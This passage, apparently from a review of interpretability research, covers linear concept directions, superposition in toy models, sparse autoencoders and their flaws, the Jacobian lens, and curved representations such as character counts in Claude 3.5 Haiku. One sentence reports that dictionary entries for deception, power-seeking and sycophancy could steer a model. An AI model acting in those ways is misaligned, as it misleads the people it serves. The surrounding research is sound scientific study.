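Word statistics may also explain why a concept can correspond to a direction. Suppose the dot product of two words' vectors equals the logarithm of how many times more often they appear together than chance would predict. The difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" then measures how much more strongly each neighbouring word is associated with "queen" than with "king". If, for every neighbour, including "she" and "her", the ratio is the same for "woman" over "man" as for "queen" over "king", the two pairs must have the same vector difference, provided the neighbours' vectors span the space. The equality is exact under these assumptions, but real text satisfies them only roughly.

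Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested the link to word statistics in two larger models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B. For relations such as country to capital, they tried to use a linear map to predict the model's final activations for the second item from its middle-layer activations for the first. This worked when the two items often appeared together in the training data. It failed for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive, even though earlier work had found that models learn both kinds of relation well. This is a correlation, and nobody has shown that frequency causes the difference.

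*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that supports the same conclusion. Under certain conditions, if one model has such a linear property, so does every model that assigns the same probabilities to text. In that case, the property could not be an accident of one training run.

None of the proofs covers the middle layers, where Lee and colleagues find that experiments usually report the clearest directions. Park and colleagues' results and those in *On the Origins* apply to the activations just before the final scores, and several of the known non-linear cases come from the last layer. One suggested explanation for the middle layers is that directions are convenient for neurons to use. Each neuron begins with a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction. This is a good reason to expect training to favour directions,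 but it isn't yet a proof.

### From readable directions to used ones

According to Shi and colleagues, many properties of the input are linearly readable even in networks with random weights, where no later layer has learned to use them. Trained networks show a milder version of this mismatch between what is readable and what the network uses. In one experiment that they describe, single neurons reliably detected French text. Deleting one such neuron raised the loss by 8 percent in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2 percent in one with 6.9 billion.

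In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner try to predict from the weights which directions in a large learned dictionary will affect the model's output. The question "What is the color of grass?" activated two directions that looked alike, because both responded to "green" and promoted green-related words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The researchers then looked at the later features each direction connected to, giving more weight to features that tend to be active at the same time as the direction. The direction that had no effect connected mainly to features for web colour codes. When they asked for the code for green instead, suppressing that direction changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

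They repeated the comparison on ten groups of three to five lookalike directions, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right one first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

| What Opus 4.7 saw | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Texts that most activate the direction | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
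| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The standard descriptions were barely better than chance. Using downstream connections helped modestly, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. The work complicates the claim that representation comes before algorithms, because the researchers had to look at the computation the second direction fed to find out that it stood for green as a colour code. A theory may have to work out what the states mean and what the steps do at the same time.

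### Directions for words the model could say

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which selects directions by their effect on possible output. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. The paper compares models and brains only by function and takes no position on whether models have experiences.

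Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change to the activations at one layer would alter the final activations, at the same position and at later ones. The researchers average these sensitivities over a thousand prompts to get one matrix for each layer. Combining a layer's matrix with the model's final word-scoring step gives a vector for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging is meant to capture what an activation generally disposes the model to say, rather than its effect in one context. At a typical middle-layer position, about 25 of these vectors are active at once. The J-space is the set of activations that such small combinations of vectors can form. It accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in activations.

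Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the answer became 6. On 50 similar prompts, swaps produced the matching new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

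Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model was still computing the answer from the intermediate concept, and that the "ant" vector didn't work only because it already partly encoded "6".

The researchers also tested ordinary concept vectors, which they built by subtracting averages, without the lens. They split each vector into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it. In the other, they used prompts like the spider one.

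| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers | Answer followed the new intermediate concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the averaged vector | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part held only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance in the first experiment and 10 to 15 percent in the second. The remainder worked mostly by changing the J-space later. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed, the remainder's success rate fell to zero in the first experiment and to 6 percent in the second. Most of an averaged vector can therefore be irrelevant to the step under study, even if the whole vector is an excellent probe. The naming result partly follows from the method, since the lens selects directions for their effect on words. The reasoning result is more informative because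 the intermediate concept never appears in the model's output.

Whether the model uses a direction also depends on the task. Swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while the model processed a Spanish passage made it name the language as French and offer Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, the model did so in fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in all these cases, so the same readable direction drove some of the model's behaviour but not the rest. Deleting the ten most active lens vectors at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to nearly zero but left sentiment classification and multiple-choice tests almost unchanged.

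The lens has no vector for a concept without a single-token name, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. Swapping number words often failed, perhaps because the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens has the wrong vectors for them. Shi and colleagues note that limited access to Anthropic's models makes the experiments hard for others to repeat.

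## Storing more concepts than there are dimensions

A layer with 4,096 activations can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. A language model probably needs more concepts than that, since its training text mentions countless people, places, products and points of grammar. If each concept has its own direction, some of the directions must overlap, meaning they aren't at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use overlapping directions to store more concepts in a layer than it has dimensions.

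The hypothesis would explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties. If it is true, algorithms would also be harder to find, because their intermediate quantities would not line up with the neurons or with any other set of perpendicular axes.

### A network small enough to understand

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do store extra features this way when the features are rare enough. Each input is a list *x* of *n* made-up features. A feature is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The features stand for the neurons of an imagined larger network in which every neuron has one meaning. The small network compresses them into *m* numbers, *h* = *Wx*, and then tries to recover the original list with the same weights:

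*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is one feature's direction. Multiplying *h* by *W*ᵀ gives the dot product of *h* with each direction, *b* adds a constant to each result, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance.

Without the ReLU, the loss comes down to two sums:

Σ *I*ᵢ(1 − |*w*ᵢ|²)² + Σ *I*ⱼ(*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²

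The first term penalizes leaving features out. The second penalizes interference, summed over all pairs of different features. Interference arises when a reading along one feature's direction picks up another feature. In this linear network, storing more than *m* features never helps.

The ReLU changes this, as Shi and colleagues show with two on-or-off features that share a single number. Let *h* be the first feature minus the second. If only the first is on, *h* is 1, and if only the second is on, *h* is −1. ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*) then recover both features. The network fails only when both are on, because *h* is then 0, the same as when both are off. If each feature is independently on 5 percent of the time, the expected squared error is 0.005. Storing one feature perfectly and always reporting the other as off gives an error of 0.05. Sharing the number gives a lower error whenever each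 feature is on less than half the time.

Elhage and colleagues observed the same trade-off when they trained networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and did not store the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon.

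The switches between arrangements are abrupt. In one experiment, the researchers started from a regular pentagon, with each feature active 5 percent of the time, and made one feature rarer. Its neighbours gradually moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement became two opposite pairs with the rare feature left out. Gradient descent had trouble moving from one arrangement to another, so even here, finding the best arrangement was a separate problem from determining which one was best. The researchers therefore trained each network several times and kept the best result.

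### Interference in the pentagon

Five directions spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart. The cosine between neighbours is 0.31, and between directions two steps apart it is −0.81. When only feature 1 is on, at full strength, reading along the five directions gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, but the two neighbouring features still read 0.31 even though they are off.

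A negative bias can remove these too. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading sets the neighbours to zero, but it also lowers feature 1 to 0.69. Lengthening every direction to 1.20 and setting the bias to −0.45 restores feature 1 to 1 and keeps the others at zero. The trained pentagons also have a slightly negative bias and adjusted lengths. However, a negative bias also removes weak signals. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, a feature at 0.3 reads as zero.

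The method breaks down when two features that are not neighbours are on together.

| Feature | Only 1 on: raw reading | After bias and ReLU | 1 and 3 on: raw reading | After bias and ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are on, the network detects neither and instead outputs feature 2, which is off. No decoder could fix this, because features 1 and 3 together produce exactly the same point as feature 2 alone at strength 0.62. The error is less harmful when the active features are neighbours. If 1 and 2 are both on, the network outputs 1.45 for each and zero for the rest, so it identifies the right features but overstates their strength.

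The pentagon works because such collisions are rare. If each of the five features is independently active 5 percent of the time, 77 percent of inputs have no active feature, 20 percent have one, and only 2.3 percent have two or more. No other arrangement of five unit vectors in a plane has less total overlap. The squared cosines between different vectors, with each pair counted twice, add up to 7.5, which Shi and colleagues give as the minimum.

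### When features occur together

Features in real data are often correlated. For example, a text that mentions snow is more likely than most to mention winter. Elhage and colleagues found that a network tended to give perpendicular directions to features that always occurred together, or neighbouring directions if there was no room. If two features never occurred together, it tended to give them opposite directions, which lets the ReLU remove the interference. When it had very little room, the network merged two correlated features and stored only their sum.

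Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, repeated the exercise with correlations from real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of Wikipedia text, and the network had to recover the list after compressing it. Interference sometimes helped. "December" added to the reading for "Christmas", usually correctly, because the words tend to occur together. The network recovered "Beatles" and the band members' surnames very poorly when each was the only word in the input, but explained more than half of their variance in real passages. In 81 percent of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reading. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false positive.

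Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of superposition. In linear superposition, the directions overlap but a linear decoder can still recover the feature to a chosen accuracy. In non-linear superposition, only a decoder with a non-linear step, such as ReLU, can do this. The two features that shared one number are in non-linear superposition. A linear decoder explains at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while the ReLU decoder explains nearly all of it.

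The names of the months were in linear superposition, and a linear decoder explained 98 percent of their variance. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. The cut-off between the two groups was whether a linear decoder could explain half of a word's variance, so linear probes would do poorly on most of the words this network had stored.

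Training settings also affect how features are arranged. To filter out interference, the network needs a direction of about length one for every feature, so its squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. A network that exploits correlations needs only enough weight for the squares to add up to the number of dimensions. Weight decay, which Furman credits for the trigonometric method in modular addition, therefore favours the second arrangement. Prieto and colleagues found that clusters of related words faded as they widened the network and returned when they added weight decay. A theory of how features are arranged would have to include the statistics of the data and the training rule as well as the number of dimensions.

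### How many features fit

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, worked out how many features can be on at once before ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*) fails. They treat each feature as either on or off, and count the output as correct if it is above zero for exactly the features that are on.

One of their examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, arranged so that every pair of directions has a cosine of 1/7 or −1/7. When any three features are on, a feature that is off reads at most 3/7, which happens when all three overlaps are positive. A feature that is on reads at least 5/7, since the other two can each subtract 1/7, so a threshold between the two values always works. With four features on, both limits are 4/7, and no threshold is guaranteed to work for every combination. But the researchers show a case with six features on in which the method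 finds all six, because positive and negative overlaps largely cancel.

This gap between the worst case and the typical case widens as *m* grows. For good arrangements of directions, the number of active features that the method can always handle grows like the square root of *m*. If features switch on at random, the method succeeds with high probability up to about *m* divided by the logarithm of *n*. With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, and ignoring constant factors, the method can handle 64 active features in the worst case and about 300 in the random case.

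These limits apply to the number of features active at one time. The total number stored, *n*, can be far larger, and for a fixed number of active features it can grow exponentially with width. The limit also depends on the decoder. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that works for every combination of *k* active features needs a width that grows roughly as *k*². A decoder that solves a new optimisation problem for each input needs a width of only about *k* log(*n*/*k*), if the features are suitably arranged. A network's next layer only computes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear rule, so it may be unable to use features that such a decoder could recover. We therefore need to know what the later layers compute to determine how many of a layer's features the network itself can use.

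### Storing features and computing with them

An algorithm has to compute new quantities as well as store old ones, and computing them takes more neurons. A layer of width *m* can store exponentially many sparse features. But Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit (2024) that limits how many yes-or-no combinations of features, such as "feature 3 and feature 8 are both on", a network can compute. If a network of width *m* with fixed depth and precision must be able to compute any chosen list of such combinations, the list can contain at most about *m*²/log *m* of them. A network specialised for one list can sometimes compute more.

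Whether training finds such solutions can depend on the loss function. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 features. The network's loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the setup had accidentally mixed the features together in the target, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained on a corrected version of the task. With squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it handled all of them, spreading each over five to seven neurons. The number of neurons and the task were the same in both cases, so knowing them would not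 have been enough to predict which procedure would form.

### Signs of superposition in language models

Polysemantic neurons are common in language models, but they are weak evidence for superposition. A network can store two features at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from its two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap. Shi and colleagues also cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found polysemantic neurons in networks with enough room for every feature. Random starting weights can push several features onto one neuron, and training may never separate them.

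Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found more specific evidence in the early layers of the Pythia models. Single neurons responded both to a compound word and to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three neurons distinguished it almost perfectly from other combinations of its parts. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a prediction about loss. A toy model suggests that if interference limits a model's accuracy, loss should fall in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of dimensions. That is an exponent of 1, and they measured an exponent of 0.91 in open language models. Their analysis covers only the final word-scoring step and treats each token as a feature. Neither study shows by a direct count that a layer has more features than dimensions. Superposition in language models is a well-motivated inference, and the demonstrations come from networks whose features the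 researchers chose.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody knows a language model's features in advance, so researchers have to estimate them. Standard methods such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which is too few under superposition. A sparse autoencoder can return many more. It is a small second network that researchers train on the activations *h* from one layer of the language model.

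Its encoder gives each entry in a large dictionary a strength:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ)

Its decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the entries' directions *d*ᵢ in those amounts, plus a constant:

*ĥ* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ|*d*ᵢ|

The first term measures how much the rebuilt activations differ from the originals. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero. It includes the length of *d*ᵢ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

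In the pentagon example, suppose the dictionary already contains the five directions, each of length one, and only feature 1 is on. Entry 1 at strength 1 rebuilds the activations exactly. So do entries 2 and 5 at strength 1.62 each, but their strengths add up to 3.24, so the penalty favors using entry 1, which is correct. The penalty also makes entry 1's strength slightly too low. With *λ* = 0.2, the total loss is lowest at a strength of 0.9, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error in rebuilding.

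When features 1 and 3 are on, the correct answer has a penalty of 2, while entry 2 alone reconstructs the same point with a penalty of 0.62, so the autoencoder will use entry 2. Its reconstruction can be excellent even though it identifies the wrong feature.

### Scaling Monosemanticity

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues published the method's best-known demonstration, *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, and trained three dictionaries. Earlier work had used much smaller models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on larger ones.

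| Entries in the dictionary | Share inactive over 10 million tokens |
| --- | --- |
| 1,048,576 | 2% |
| 4,194,304 | 35% |
| 33,554,432 | 65% |

On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and each dictionary accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Many entries had clear subjects. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others responded to sarcasm or to errors in code.

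Templeton and colleagues checked whether an entry's supposed concept was really present when the entry was active, partly by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate passages from 0 to 3. To test whether the entry affected behaviour, they changed its strength while the model was running and looked for the behaviour its label predicted. They report that entries could steer the model in the expected ways, including entries related to deception, power-seeking and sycophancy. They warn against reading too much into this, since a model can know about lying without lying. Steering also doesn't show that the model uses those exact directions when it runs normally, and they acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to check whether the entries capture the model's computations.

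### Are the entries the network's own units?

Researchers don't get the same dictionary of concepts each time they analyse a network, which suggests that a dictionary doesn't simply list the concepts the network uses. Shi and colleagues report that entries at one dictionary size break down into entries at another, so a general concept in a small dictionary may appear as several narrower ones in a large dictionary. In one case, an ordinary autoencoder had 593 entries near a single direction, while one that Braun and colleagues (2024) trained to preserve the model's output and later activations had two. Changing that direction had almost no effect on the output after the first token. Braun and colleagues also found that autoencoders trained only to preserve the output learned different entries from different random seeds.

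The sparsity penalty causes a further error called absorption. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" as perpendicular directions of length one. Using both entries for the word "short" adds 2 to the penalty, while a single entry that combines them adds only 1.41, the length of their sum. The dictionary therefore tends to acquire an entry for "short" that includes its first letter, and the "begins with S" entry does not activate on that word. A researcher would see a detector for S that looks clean but misses some words for no apparent reason. On one benchmark for first letters, a standard type of autoencoder had an absorption score of 0.49, where lower is better.

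Researchers can directly measure how many of the true directions a dictionary recovers if they generate the activations themselves. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 entries. Two common types of autoencoder explained about 67 percent of the variance, yet only three of the 3,200 directions had a close match in the dictionary. Another type, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent in the same test, so the result depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, recovery ranged from 7 to 43 percent across types.

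Dictionaries can be tested on networks trained on board games, because what these networks represent is partly known. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on a transformer that had learned chess from game records, and scored how well single entries identified facts about the board. The best dictionaries scored 0.48, against 0.11 for dictionaries trained on the same transformer with random weights, so the entries do reflect something the transformer had learned. But linear probes scored 0.98, which means the dictionaries missed much of the board information in the transformer.

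Korznikov and colleagues ran a stricter control on language models. They kept the trained model but froze part of the autoencoder at its random starting values, or let its directions move only slightly.

| Test | Fully trained dictionary | Random or nearly random directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting an entry's activity from a written description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept from one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
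| Changing a chosen attribute by editing entries | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A high score on these tests is therefore little evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions. Even if a person or a model can easily describe an entry, it may not be a unit of the network.

Dictionaries have also been disappointing in practice. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) used dictionary entries to detect concepts when labelled data were scarce, unbalanced, noisy or different from the test data. Ordinary logistic regression did better on average in all four situations, although dictionaries did better on some datasets. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that dictionaries were not competitive with simpler methods for detecting concepts or steering models.

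### The case for dictionaries

Some of these results are less damaging than they look. In the controls with random directions, other parts still learned from the model's activations. These controls fell further behind trained dictionaries, by 3.0 to 7.9 percent, when researchers could combine five entries. They also did markedly worse when Makelov and colleagues tested control over how the model names who receives an object. On that task, autoencoders trained on relevant sentences came close to the dictionary the researchers built by hand from known attributes.

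The benchmarks are flawed too. Chanin (2026) gave one popular test a perfect set of answers for a quarter of the features in an artificial dataset, and that set scored below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. A ranking from such a test is weak evidence of which dictionary is better, or of whether any of them is good.

Even when a probe outperforms a dictionary, the dictionary can still be useful, because a probe needs someone to name the concept first. A dictionary can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, and researchers can then test each one by other means. Not all developers of dictionaries claim that entries and features are the same thing. Gemma Scope is a public collection of more than 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope's developers say that many entries probably overlap and that 30 million entries would not establish that there are 30 million features.

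This is a reasonable defence of using dictionaries for exploration, but accepting it means giving up the stronger hope that they would list the units a theory of algorithm formation needs. An autoencoder is built on the assumptions that features are single directions, that few are active at once, and that each is present at one layer. It would still return a dictionary even if training had formed an algorithm around some other kind of quantity.

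### Newer methods

Several newer designs change the sparsity rule. Gated autoencoders compute separately whether an entry is active and how strong it is, which corrects the shrinkage from 1 to 0.9 in the pentagon example. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest entries for each input. BatchTopK sets only the average number kept per input, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry.

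Matryoshka autoencoders address absorption by requiring the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the activations by itself, then a larger part, and so on. General entries therefore have to represent even the cases that specialised entries also cover. On the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, this reduced the absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05, but also lowered explained variance by two percentage points. The method had no clear advantage in recovering known facts about board games.

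Larger dictionaries may not close the remaining gap either. Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to the variance that dictionaries of different sizes leave unexplained in a larger Gemma 2 model. The curve levels off at about 19 percent, though this is an extrapolation, and a different kind of method might do better. A linear map from the activations predicts part of the error, so some of the unexplained variance has a simple structure.

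Other methods analyze a model's computation instead of its activations. A transcoder learns a sparse substitute for an MLP layer, whose entries connect the layer's input to its output. In an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder that spanned several layers and had 10 million entries. About 61 percent of the paths from input to output, weighted by strength, ran entirely through its entries, compared with 37 percent for separate single-layer transcoders of the same total size. The other 39 percent passed through error terms, which represent what the transcoder failed to reproduce.

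Olah, Turner and Conerly argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025) that superposition also leaves interference in the weights between features, and that this is a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general instead of on one prompt. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits the weights themselves into components instead of using a dictionary of activations. One of its test cases is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, where the right answer is known to be one component for each column of *W*.

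## Concepts that form circles, curves and hierarchies

A sparse autoencoder gives each concept its own direction, but one direction can't represent the structure of some concepts. If a network arranged the days of the week along a line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends even though they are neighbours. On a circle with a seventh of a turn between days, all neighbouring days are next to each other, and "two days later" is always a rotation of about 103 degrees. Small networks trained on modular addition use circles like this, and language models trained on ordinary text form them too.

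### When two dimensions make one feature

A circle lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to describe it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a test for whether such a pair is one feature or two. They call a feature reducible if researchers can rotate and shift its axes so that it splits into parts *a* and *b* in one of two ways. Either the parts are statistically independent,

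*p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)

or the feature is a mixture, meaning that *b* is always zero on one separate group of inputs. Latitude and longitude might be independent in this sense. Dog breeds with one direction each would be a mixture, since a dog of one breed has zero on the others. A feature that no rotation and shift can split is irreducible.

The two coordinates of the weekday circle are not independent, because a day with a cosine of 1 must have a sine of 0. A line also crosses a circle at most twice, so *b* can be zero for at most two of the seven days. Strictly, even two such days would make the circle a mixture, so Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility. They calculate how much information the two parts still share after the best rotation, and how many points lie in a narrow band around a line.

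The researchers expected an autoencoder to represent an irreducible feature with many similar dictionary entries. So they grouped the entries of GPT-2's dictionaries by direction, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored 1,000 groups for irreducibility. Weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century formed circles, and all three groups ranked in the top 28. The researchers could interpret few of the other high-scoring groups, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

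A model can have the circle of weekdays without being able to calculate with it. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", while the larger Mistral 7B answered 31. To test whether Mistral and Llama 3 8B use their circles, Engels and colleagues replaced one day's coordinates with those of another, calculated from the cosine and sine of its angle. They set the rest of that token's activations to their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the token's activations. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

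### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how a model computes with a manifold, which here means a curve or surface in activation space. The researchers studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width, such as old emails. In their main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word needs ten, including its space and full stop. The model must compute that only eight characters remain, although its input doesn't include the length of any token or line.

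Attention heads in the first layer begin the count. Each head's output is a rough estimate based on the number of tokens since the last line break, an average length of about four characters per token, and a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Each output lies almost along a line, but the outputs of several heads add up to a curve. The five most important heads predict the count with an *R*² of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, and heads in the next layer help raise this to 0.97.

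The researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of its variance. Ten dictionary entries cover overlapping parts of the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from 45 to 65. A linear probe also predicts the count with an *R*² of 0.985, so a researcher who used only the probe could have concluded that the count was a single direction.

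A single direction would work badly because, with equal steps between counts, the vector for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and the model's rescaling steps remove much of the difference in length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise between these two options, and fitting it into six dimensions makes it ripple. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, counts further apart have opposed ones, and counts further apart still have slightly similar ones. The same interference arises in superposition.

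The curve also lets the model compare the count with the line width, which the line-break tokens carry on a similar curve. An attention head transforms the activations of two tokens and takes their dot product, which determines how strongly one attends to the other. A plain circle shows how this can work. Put a count *i* at the angle *i*θ and a width *k* at *k*θ, and let the head rotate the count by a further εθ. The dot product is then

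cos((*k* − *i* − ε)θ)

The score peaks when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width. If θ is 2 degrees and ε is 5, the score is 1 at 45 characters out of 50 and at 75 out of 80, but 0.64 at 20 out of 50. Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but some of the model's heads rotate the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. If the count and the width were each represented in one dimension, a head could only multiply them, and the product doesn't peak where the two nearly match.

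One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines about three heads with different offsets. The sum of their outputs separates all the values in the relevant range.

To decide whether the next word fits on the line, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Adding the two vectors gives a point for each combination, and a flat boundary separates the combinations where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

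The interventions support this account. Removing the six count dimensions had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. In the 42-character example, Gurnee and colleagues changed whether the model broke the line by subtracting the average vector for 42 and adding the one for another count, only within those six dimensions.

They also used the mechanism to cause a mistake. Some of the heads attend to the string "@@" in records of code changes, where counting may need to start from that string. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only moderate effects.

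The model compares count and width using a rotation, so in this case the shape is part of the algorithm. The ten dictionary entries describe the same computation, but in many more pieces. The researchers needed those entries to find the curve, because they had earlier used probes to look for the wrong quantities. They had to work out the representation and the algorithm together. They did not establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

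### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts form a hierarchy instead of a sequence. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) starts from concepts such as "animal", which have no natural opposite to subtract. It gives each concept a vector whose length matters as well as its direction, so that the "animal" vector has the same dot product with the output vector of every animal word. A set of categories then forms a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one category's vector at each corner. Four kinds of animal, for example, form a tetrahedron.

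"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" derives the geometry of a hierarchy from the requirement that steering a model from "bird" to "mammal" should not change the probability of "animal". The vector for "animal" must then be perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". For example, "animal" could be (1, 0, 0), "mammal" (1, 1, 0) and "bird" (1, 0, 1). Moving from "bird" to "mammal" leaves the first number unchanged. The paper reports this pattern for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3, using WordNet, a database that arranges words by relations such as "a bird is an animal".

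Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that random data give similar results. For example, suppose four animal words have perpendicular unit vectors, and a concept's vector is the average over its words. "Animal" is then (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). If the first two words are mammals, "mammal" is (½, ½, 0, 0). Subtracting "animal" from "mammal" gives (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is exactly perpendicular to "animal". The same is true whichever two words are chosen, so perpendicularity can't show that the model has sorted the words correctly.

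Nava and Wyart (2026) give a more informative explanation in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. How often words appear together falls roughly exponentially with their distance in WordNet. They prove that if co-occurrence depends only on this distance, the main axes of variation split an evenly branching hierarchy from coarse to fine. The first split separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The pattern appears in early word embeddings and in Gemma 2B's output vectors. An artificial embedding built only from the co-occurrence curve also shows the near-perpendicularity that Park and colleagues found. A model could therefore have this geometry without any mechanism dedicated to hierarchies.

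Concept vectors can also miss a hierarchy that the model does represent. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) studied mathematical concepts, because definitions settle which of them include which others. Concept vectors built by subtracting averages tracked how close two concepts were, but identified which one included the other no better than chance, even with Park and colleagues' estimator. Yet in two models, a probe could tell true statements from near misses, such as calling a group abelian when it isn't, with scores of about 0.85 and 0.98. The failure therefore came from how the vectors were built, since vectors built from questions about particular objects captured much of the missing information about which objects belong to which concept.

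### Beliefs about a hidden process

In some cases, theory predicts the shape before anyone looks at the network. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), from the research group Simplex, describes an experiment with a process that moves at random between three hidden states and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on its current state. An ideal observer who sees only the tokens would track the probability of each state.

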